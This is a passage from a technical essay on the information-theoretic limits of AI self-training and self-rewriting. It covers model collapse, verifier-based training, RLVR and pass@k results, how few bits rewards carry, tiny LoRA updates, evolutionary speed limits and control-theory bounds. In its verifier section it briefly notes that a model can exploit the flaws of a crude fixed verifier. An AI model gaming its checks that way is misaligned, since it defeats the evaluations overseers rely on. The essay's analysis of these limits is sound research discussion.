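Most proposals for self-training keep some outside data. In an early 2026 version of his paper, Zenil modelled this by taking a share α_t of generation t's training data from outside and the rest from its predecessor. He argued that the model sequence degenerates if α_t tends to zero, and called a technological singularity, understood as fully autonomous retraining, "mathematically incompatible with sustained growth". Using several models would only delay the outcome, because models that train on one another's output still form a closed loop.

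The revised version withdraws the claim that the outside share has to stay above some fixed level. If every generation fits its mixture exactly, generation t removes a fraction α_t of the remaining error, so the part of the initial error left after t generations is

(1 − α_0)(1 − α_1) … (1 − α_(t−1)).

For α_t = 1/(t+2), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The product of the first t factors cancels to 1/(t+1), which tends to zero. For α_t = 1/(t+2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which never falls below one half.

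| Share of outside data | Initial error left after 9 generations | After 999 generations | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1% | 91% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(t+2) | 10% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(t+2)² | 55% | 50.05% | 50% |

The outcome depends on whether the shares add up to infinity. The shares 1/(t+2) do, although their running total grows very slowly, while the shares 1/(t+2)² add up to only about 0.64.

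The original claim still holds if each generation also adds a random error with a fixed variance σ² to the model's average output. With no outside data, the accumulated variance after t generations is tσ². With an outside-data share of 1/(t+2), it is about tσ²/3, which also grows without limit. A vanishing share is therefore enough only if the new errors also shrink.

The share of new observations in the training data can shrink without the accumulated variance growing indefinitely. Suppose the agent collects 1,000 new observations in every generation and mixes them with more and more of its own output, so that their share falls as 1/(t+2) in generation t. The training set then grows linearly, sampling errors get smaller, and the accumulated variance levels off at about half of what a sample of 1,000 would give. The agent still learns from the world at a constant rate, even when its own output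 makes up nearly all its training data.

The other withdrawn claim was that a learner can exceed the limit set by the data-processing inequality by favouring hypotheses that short programs can express. The argument in the early version was that this preference counts as additional information from outside. But a preference fixed in advance is part of B, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes any information it carries about M.

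Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will probably predict 10, because "list the even numbers" is a short rule. Infinitely many other rules produce the same four numbers but continue differently. Preferring short rules assumes that the world is simple, and we can test that assumption only by seeing more numbers.

Zenil's own experiment gives such preferences modest support. It used 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of bits. Several methods used the first 16 bits to predict 64 later ones. A small neural network trained on those 16 bits was right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A method that searched an explicit list of rules and gave shorter ones more weight reached 65%. Giving all the matching rules equal weight did better, at 75%. The search had a large advantage over the network because the hidden rules came from the same families as the list, so much of the needed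 information was already in B.

### Experiments on model collapse

"Model collapse" is the decline of generative models that train on their predecessors' output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that indiscriminate training on such output causes irreversible defects, in which rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the generations: samples are finite, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best model available. The 1/N formula covers only the first source, so it is an optimistic estimate.

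The early experiments mostly replaced each generation's training data with new output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens (words or parts of words). Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. They trained the next model from scratch, either on the new collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

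When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the error on held-out text rose with every generation, for every model size. By the eighth generation, a model with 125 million parameters produced nonsense words. When data accumulated instead, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers also tested a training set that grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's output. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Larger language models wrote TinyStories, so "real" data here just means data from outside the loop.

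Results for other kinds of data were similar but less clear-cut. In a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, error rose over eight generations of replacement but stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Models that generate faces ended up producing nearly the same face in every picture under replacement. Under accumulation, they still got worse, but more slowly, and lost details such as glasses.

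Linear regression shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose each generation fits a line to data with random noise and then generates new noisy data from its fitted line. Under replacement, each generation adds a full new error, so the total squared error after 100 generations is 100 times the error of the first fit. Under accumulation, the ith batch is only 1/i of the data. Its noise moves the line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. However long this continues, the total stays below

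1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first error. If the training set grows but contains only new output, each generation adds 1/i instead. The total is then about 5.2 times the first error after 100 generations, and it grows without limit.

However, accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions, according to a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). The same paper cites a 2026 finding that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. According to *Context Collapse*, a proof shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

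That last result uses a different definition of "collapse" from Gerstgrasser and colleagues', which is why the two seem to contradict each other. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a sequence of models avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error stops falling at a tolerable level avoids collapse under the first definition but may not under the second.

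A small share of outside data can prevent unlimited decline and still leave a poor model, so how much is enough also depends on how collapse is defined. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement and that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. In the simple model with random errors, a constant 1% share does keep the variance from growing forever, but the variance levels off at about 50 times that of a single generation. With a 10% share, it levels off at about five times. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution of diffusion models trained with 10% fresh data still moved further from the real one as errors accumulated.

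*Context Collapse* also mentions criticism that many of the catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training setups. This criticism seems fair for pure replacement, since a developer who still has the original data has little reason to discard it.

### A criterion from outside the model

Models in all these experiments learn to reproduce text regardless of its quality. A verifier changes this by rejecting some of the output. In the example of the coin in the closed room, a person who can see the coin settles the question with one verdict on the agent's guess. The verdict is an observation, so it belongs in D, and the inequality still holds.

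The verdicts given by the rules of chess, proof checkers and code tests do not depend on the probability a model assigns to its own answer. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a model that comes to favour a losing line of play will lose games, however strongly it favours that line. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by a stated rule, so it rejects a fluent but invalid proof. A code test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one.

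The verdicts are based on different sources of knowledge, though. If B already contains the rules of chess or the axioms of arithmetic, the agent gets from verdicts based on them only what it could have computed itself. But whoever wrote a test suite may know things about users' needs that the agent doesn't, and the agent then gets a little of that knowledge from each verdict. Zenil points out that instruments and experiments can also supply outside knowledge without human help.

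In an experiment with the same kind of hidden rules, Zenil compared three loops that each started with eight true bits and ran for 14 cycles. In the closed loop, the agent chose a rule that fitted its data, used the rule to generate another bit and added it to the data. In the other two, an outside source supplied the true value of one unknown bit per cycle, which is equivalent to saying whether a guess at that bit is right. One of these loops received a bit at a random position, and the other received the bit at the position where the candidate rules disagreed most.

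| Loop | Accuracy on later bits | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| outside check at random positions | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| outside check where rules disagree most | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three agents stayed fully consistent with the data they had accepted, so consistency did not show which had learned anything. The successful loops needed few verdicts because the problem was small. Identifying one of the benchmark's 11,250 rules takes about 13.5 bits, and the agents started with eight bits of the sequence and could receive 14 more.

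A verifier can also fail. In the early version of the paper, Zenil objected that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended work, such as writing or scientific reasoning. A verifier that learns from the model's output may decline along with the model, and if the verifier is a crude fixed measure, the model can exploit its flaws.

The harm an imperfect verifier does depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also a random 5% of wrong ones. Training on the accepted answers gives a model that is right about 83% of the time, and another round brings it to about 99%. Now suppose that 1% of the answers are correct, while 5% contain a particular error that the verifier never catches. The accepted answers include five with that error for every correct one. Further rounds do not change that ratio, because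 the verifier always accepts both kinds.

Judging only final answers also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much truncating a model's written reasoning changes its answer, and whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correct answers did not guarantee good results on either measure. A successor trained on such reasoning may therefore learn steps that did not contribute to the correct answer.

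### Whether verified answers add ability

Many language models now train by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. In the idealised case, the new model keeps only the correct solutions and scales up their probabilities:

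new probability of y = old probability of y / old probability of being correct.

A model that was right 20% of the time on a problem is then always right, and each correct solution is five times as likely as before. The correct solutions keep their relative frequencies, and a solution with a probability of zero stays at zero. On this view, RLVR only shifts probability toward correct solutions the model could already produce.

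Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model, before RLVR, solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RLVR, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the expected score rises from 3.5% to 40%. With 128 attempts per problem, where one correct attempt is enough, the expected score is about 96% for the base model and 50% for the trained one.

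In the mathematics experiments, the researchers mainly compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained with RLVR. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Two other trained models started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but were also overtaken. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results.

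Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. Guessing is also unlikely to produce programs that pass a full set of tests.

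Yue and colleagues also found that the base model is already reasonably likely to produce the trained model's reasoning. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of solutions it can find.

Whether RLVR counts as adding capability depends on how many attempts the model is allowed and whether its answers can be checked. RLVR greatly improves performance on a single attempt, which is the relevant measure for a user who cannot check answers. It can reduce performance when the model is allowed 128 attempts and the work of checking them is not counted, as when someone searches for a proof with a proof checker.

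The boundary also depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives every sequence of words a probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would solve any problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. (Their sampling procedure excluded the least likely words at each step, which puts some sequences out of reach.) "Beyond the base model" therefore means beyond what the model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

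Replies to the paper have looked for ways to move that boundary. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary RLVR tends to stay inside it, and explains that the model learns from its own successes, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves in training. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure before rewards become informative, and that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can provide it. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate to 5%, for example, 56% of the groups would contain a success.

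The idealised formula's main weakness as a description of neural networks is that it treats each problem separately, whereas training on one problem changes a model's behaviour on others. Suppose a model carries out each step of a calculation correctly 70% of the time, and RLVR on short calculations raises this to 95%. If errors are independent, its chance of completing a 30-step calculation rises from about 0.002% to 21%. The base model would have only about a 0.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Training that only made existing steps more reliable would therefore have brought a new class of problems within reach.

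This possibility is part of the current dispute. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes reinforcement learning's contribution to "a few decisions the base model would not make". The paper cites *ProRL*, which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundary, and *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, which claims that models learn new skills by composing old ones. It also cites *Reasoning with Sampling*, which is closer to Yue and colleagues and claims that better sampling shows that the base model is smarter than people think.

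These positions are all consistent with the data-processing inequality, since a base model's training data may already imply solutions that the model would almost never write down. Facts that the data doesn't imply have to come from elsewhere. One source is distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that distillation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. They regard their negative result as a limit of current methods and suggest letting models interact with an environment over many steps, which would also give the models new observations to learn from.

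## How fast feedback can rewrite an agent, and how much it can store

Reinforcement learning brings outside information into a model through verdicts on its attempts, and a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. If attempts succeed with probability p, a verdict carries on average

H(p) = p log 1/p + (1 − p) log 1/(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01, because the agent could have predicted nearly all the failures. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits.

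An agent that sees the correct answer learns more from hard questions than from easy ones. If it would have given that answer with probability p, seeing it provides log(1/p) bits of information.

| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |

The personal blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise one value out of N. The runs reportedly confirmed the prediction that a model shown the value needs a fixed number of episodes, while one told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number proportional to N. If the feedback were "too high" or "too low" instead, ten guesses would be enough for N = 1,024, as in the search through a list of running totals.

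Picking the best of N candidate successors supplies at most log₂ N bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 candidates, whether a verifier or a person makes the choice. Each additional bit requires twice as many candidates. Splitting the same 1,024 candidates into 512 pairs and picking the better of each yields up to 512 bits, but the agent benefits from all of them only if it can combine what it learns from the 512 winners.

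### From the verdict to the parameters

Language models usually learn from rewards by a policy-gradient method. The agent makes an attempt and computes S, the change in its parameters that would make the same attempt more likely. It then multiplies S by a number A, the advantage, which is positive if the attempt went better than average and negative if it went worse.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applied the data-processing inequality to this update. S may consist of billions of numbers, but given the training so far, it depends only on the agent's own choices and carries no information about the unknown reward function R. Whatever the update reveals about R must come through A:

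I(A × S; R) ≤ I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A).

If A can take B different values, one attempt conveys at most log B bits about R, however large the model is. If the agent never succeeds, A never varies, so the agent learns nothing.

In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the training run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, the limit would be about 26,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts and so received at most about 5.3 million bits.

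Some tasks need more bits than that if the agent starts with no relevant knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers environments where a policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, and assumes that every policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is optimal then gives n log m bits about the environment. With 1,000 states and four actions, this is 2,000 bits, so an agent that learns only from pass-or-fail verdicts needs at least 2,000 of them to find the optimal policy reliably.

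Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit applies to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end of each attempt, and may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning. An agent that also learns to predict its observations can gain far more information per attempt. Written criticism also carries more information than a single reward. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that adding critiques of earlier failures more than halved the number of training steps needed. The paper attributes this to the extra information in the critiques, but it posits that information gain and does not measure it.

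### Rewards compared with text

Text supplies information at every token, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and a well-trained model that also uses the context gains about 3 bits from each new token.

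A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict, so the feedback provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the figure to less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

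Ord cautions that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less from text than the text contains. Partial credit can convey more information, although a model could probably not extract 32 useful bits from a 32-bit score. Bits also differ in value, since success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website rarely matters. He expects the main drawback of reinforcement learning to be a loss of breadth, because it may improve only the skills it rewards, whereas pre-training on text improved models at thousands of things nobody had in mind.

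In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation when the model is used. This is consistent with feedback carrying little information, but it doesn't show that this is the cause.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives evidence in the other direction. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Ten steps are often enough for a strong gain, whereas pre-training achieves almost nothing in ten steps. According to the post, this is because the reward's few bits are all about the task, while most of the bits in text are about something else and act as noise.

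Training a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, which is described in the post as puzzling because such training scores every token. The puzzle comes partly from counting those tokens as information about the task. The model generated them itself, so they are not evidence about the task. With either method, the only new information is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. The two methods can still differ in how well they use that bit.

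The post accepts that the shortage of bits is real. This shortage explains why game-playing agents that started from nothing needed millions of hours of play, and why nobody teaches a model English through rewards. Developers first train a model on text similar to the task to raise its success rate and reduce the number of bits it still needs.

### Large gains from very small updates

If rewards convey so few bits, a small change to the parameters should be enough to store them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each parameter matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at its smallest setting, rank 1, adjusts 8,192.

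Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. On the model it used, Llama-3.1-8B, rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million trainable parameters, nearly ten times the 320,000 bits that the rewards could supply. In supervised training on text, low-rank LoRA learned more slowly than full fine-tuning once the data exceeded its capacity.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, uses the model's weights and random matrices to fix the possible directions of change in advance. Training then adjusts only a few coefficients, which many layers can share. Thirteen 16-bit coefficients take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

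They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics problems and averaged its scores on six benchmarks.

| Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87% of it. The paper's best-known result, 91% on the school-level benchmark GSM8K with 13 parameters, is harder to interpret because the paper lists the untrained model's score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table. The gain could therefore be 15 points or about three.

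The same 13 parameters were much less useful for imitating written solutions. Training them this way reached 83% on GSM8K, and imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation doesn't show a model which features of a solution matter, so the model has to store relevant and irrelevant details alike. A reward separates the two, because only relevant features correlate with success over many attempts.

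The size of the update also depends on what the model already knows. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar performance. Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. One theory in the paper is that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. All the tests used mathematics, so the result may not apply to other fields.

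Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked at the resulting text instead of the parameters. They let a base model write solutions and checked at every token whether a version trained by reinforcement learning would have chosen differently. Their choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. Where they differed, the trained model's token ranked, on average, about second among the base model's choices. The paper's text says it was always among the top five, but the table shows exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

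When the researchers replaced the base model's token wherever it disagreed with the trained model's, accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This was guaranteed, because both models always pick their most likely token, so the swaps reproduce the trained model's text. The more informative findings are that so few swaps were needed and that random substitutions did not help. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, changing 20 can turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

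Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among abilities instead of creating them. The token counts alone don't establish this, because every word in a novel proof can also be a first or second choice. Twenty choices between two options already allow about a million different texts.

### What the bound limits

If an agent computes its successor from its present state and F bits of feedback, with no other input or random bits, it has at most 2^F possible successors. For F = 208, this is about 4 × 10^62. The bound limits the number of possible successors, but not how much each can differ from the original. For example, if a single stored bit determines whether a program runs its chess engine or its Go engine, changing that bit changes every move the program makes.

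Similarly, the 26-byte update describes the trained model only to someone who already has the other 7.6 billion parameters. It has a large effect because those parameters already contain mathematical knowledge that the update can select. A 208-bit update to a randomly initialised network would have no such knowledge to select.

A small update has a further advantage, which is that it cannot contain the answers to many training problems. A high score on a large training set is therefore evidence that the model will also do well on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. If C is the compressed size of the update in bits, m the number of training problems and n the number of attempts at each, then with probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems falls below accuracy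 on the training problems by at most

(1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

With 456,285 problems (the size of the paper's mathematics dataset), 64 attempts at each and δ = 0.05, the bound limits the drop from a 5,000-bit update to about 7 percentage points. The limit rises to about 56 points for an update of 320,000 bits. For several million bits it exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

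To get updates this small, the researchers first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA, then trained a much smaller update to imitate it and rounded each number in that update to one of five levels. These small updates kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance in four fields, including programming and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the untrained model. The search for an update can use any amount of capacity, because the formula depends only on the final update. However, the guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems, and the model was fairly small, with 4 billion parameters.

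### The speed limit in evolution

Biologists had asked much earlier how quickly natural selection can add information to a genome. In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely it was to arise by chance. He argued that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one.

A simple case gives the usual figure of one bit per generation. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a useful gene, and half the offspring in each generation survive to breed. Even if every carrier survives, the gene's share can at most double each generation, so it takes at least ten generations to reach everyone. Picking out one individual in 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, so the limit is one bit per generation. If only a fraction s of the offspring survive, the limit is log₂(1/s) bits per generation.

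In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same title, Worden (2022) restates his result that the strength of selection on some part of an organism limits how fast the genetic information expressed in that part can grow. In most cases the limit is far below one bit per generation. He derived the limit for sexually reproducing populations, including those that split up for a time.

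Yudkowsky used the limit in a 2007 essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where he claims that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation. He combined this with the rate of copying errors, about one per 100 million DNA bases per generation. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes about one death. Selection could then maintain at most about 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

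A similar limit applies to asexual reproduction. If a genome suffers U harmful errors per generation on average, a fraction e^(−U) of offspring have none. A parent with k offspring must average at least one such child to keep its line intact, so k × e^(−U) must be at least 1, and U can be at most ln k. For two offspring, U is at most 0.69, which corresponds to about 69 million bases.

### Recombination changes the answer

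According to Worden, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. MacKay found that a species gains about one bit per generation without recombination, but can gain on the order of √G bits per generation with it, where G is the size of the genome.

Suppose a genome has G sites, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The average individual starts with half its sites right. If the sites vary independently, the number of right sites has a standard deviation of √G/2. Selection keeps the fitter half of the population, whose average is about 0.8 standard deviations higher. For G = 10^8, the standard deviation is 5,000, so one generation of selection raises the average number of right sites by about 4,000.

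Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes, so the next generation again varies around its new average and selection can repeat the step. Without recombination, good genes stay in the same genome as bad ones, and the population can do no better than copy the best combination it already has.

In the same model, a population can exceed the limit of 25 megabytes because one death can remove many harmful variants at once. Suppose 10^9 bases matter, so that each genome gains ten new harmful errors per generation. If individuals carry n harmful variants on average, the standard deviation is about √n, and removing the worse half lowers the average by about 0.8√n. This offsets the ten new errors when n is about 160. The population can therefore maintain 250 megabytes of meaningful DNA, with each individual carrying about 160 harmful variants.

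Worden objects to MacKay's assumption that fitness is additive, meaning that each correct site contributes separately. MacKay's result depends on this assumption. If a genome worked only when a thousand sites were all correct, a genome with 900 of them correct would be no fitter than a random one, and selection would gain nothing until chance produced the whole set.

Yudkowsky found MacKay's argument persuasive enough to test in a simulation. In the simulation, the amount of information that selection could maintain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of children per parent, not with the square root of genome size. He later thought it plausible that both papers were right and that the mistake was in his own calculation.

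The figure also depends on how one measures genetic information. Counting each additional right site as a bit gives 4,000 bits for the first generation in the example. One can instead measure how far the population's genomes have moved from pure chance, which is 1 − H(f) bits per site if a share f of individuals have that site right. The first generation raises f from 0.5 to 0.50004, which adds only 0.46 bits over all 10^8 sites. Later, when f is 0.75, one generation adds about 5,500 bits by this measure.

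Population geneticists have since proved a general bound for a measure of this kind. The population's size and the variation in fitness determine how fast information can accumulate. Selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on many sites.

An agent that tests possible successors faces the same choice between copying and combining. Suppose it has 100 possible edits to its code and tests 1,024 candidates, each with a random half of the edits. Keeping the best candidate uses at most 10 bits. If the agent instead compares the average score of the candidates with and without each edit, it gets evidence about all 100 edits from the same tests and can build a successor it never tested. As in MacKay's model, this works well only if the effects of the edits are roughly additive.

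### How much a network can store

Earlier experiments, which Thinking Machines Lab cites, found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. The experiments used artificial datasets with a known amount of information and trained the models for a very long time. At that rate, a model with 10^12 parameters can hold

2 × 10^12 bits = 250 gigabytes.

The model's file would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, about eight times its usable capacity. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token, so the model could memorise at most about two trillion tokens.

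This weakens one of Ord's arguments. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he checks his estimate of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10^12 parameters, or 3 × 10^13 bits, and to have trained on about 10^13 tokens. Dividing the raw size of the parameters by the number of tokens gives 3 bits per token, which matches his estimate. But if each parameter can store only 2 bits, there is room for only 0.2 bits per token. The match therefore seems to be a coincidence, and the model cannot have stored most of the information in its training text.

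Storage hardly constrains reinforcement learning. The 5.3 million bits that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have received would fill less than three millionths of the capacity of a model with 10^12 parameters. Filling that capacity at one bit per attempt would take two trillion attempts, or 2 × 10^16 tokens if each attempt uses 10,000 tokens.

Even when the data is text, training may store far less information than a model can hold. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) studies language models that update their own weights in sequence. In one test, researchers showed a model 10,000 facts, and it could afterwards recall 4,130. At 11.9 bits per fact, that is about 49,000 bits, compared with a theoretical ceiling of 5.6 billion. A strict lower bound on the stored information would be 13% to 28% lower, depending on how much the model recalled. The paper attributes the gap between storage and capacity to the training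 process, since the model had plenty of room for more facts.

The capacity of an agent's parameters does not limit what the agent can work out when needed. If the agent has the hardware, it can also keep notes in files or build a successor with more parameters.

### Physical limits

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. Overwriting all 2 × 10^12 bits in the example would take at least 6 billionths of a joule.

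Present hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^(−13) joules. That is about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, the chip still uses about 240,000 times the minimum for erasing them. Computation that erases nothing is possible in principle, and Landauer's limit does not apply to it.

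Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a sphere with a volume of one litre, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Reaching the bound would require a black hole, which at that mass would be far smaller than an atom.

In 2000, Seth Lloyd calculated the limits of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that converted all its mass into energy for computing. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, or about 5 × 10^50 for one kilogram. Lloyd estimated that the computer could store about 10^31 bits. It would have a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build or contain one.

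A kilogram of today's solid-state drives holds roughly 10^15 to 10^16 bits, at least 15 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. The gap in speed is about 35 orders of magnitude, or somewhat less if each of the chip's operations counts as many elementary ones. A computer that doubled its speed every year would take about 116 years to close a gap of 35 orders of magnitude.

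## What an observation is worth in control

An agent that rewrites itself is controlling a system, its own future self, without fully knowing its state. For example, it may not know which of its modules is faulty or how far a training run has shifted its behaviour. The successor depends on both this unknown state and the change the agent chooses. Control theorists have worked out how much an agent has to observe before it can rely on the result.

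The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave an early answer in 1956 with his law of requisite variety. Suppose a module can have any of eight faults, and a given repair always turns different faults into different results. An agent with only two repairs must use one of them on at least four faults, so at least four different results remain possible. If the faults are equally likely, this leaves at least log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the result. The agent would need eight repairs to get the same result every time.

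Ashby's count assumes that the agent knows exactly which fault it has. Without any information about the fault, an agent with eight repairs is no better off than an agent with one.

### The bound of Touchette and Lloyd

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated what the diagnosis is worth. Let X be the state before the action, C the action and X' the state afterwards. A blind controller chooses C without any information about X, while a sighted one uses a sensor. The entropy that a controller removes satisfies

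H(X) − H(X') ≤ R_blind + I(X;C),

where R_blind is the most entropy that blind action can remove from any starting distribution. By the data-processing inequality, I(X;C) is at most the information that the sensor supplies.

Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves this in three steps.

1. Consider only the occasions on which a sighted controller takes a particular action c. The state then has some distribution with entropy H(X|c). A blind controller that always took action c, starting from that distribution, would get the same result, so the action removes at most R_blind bits.
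2. Averaging over all actions gives H(X'|C) ≥ H(X|C) − R_blind.
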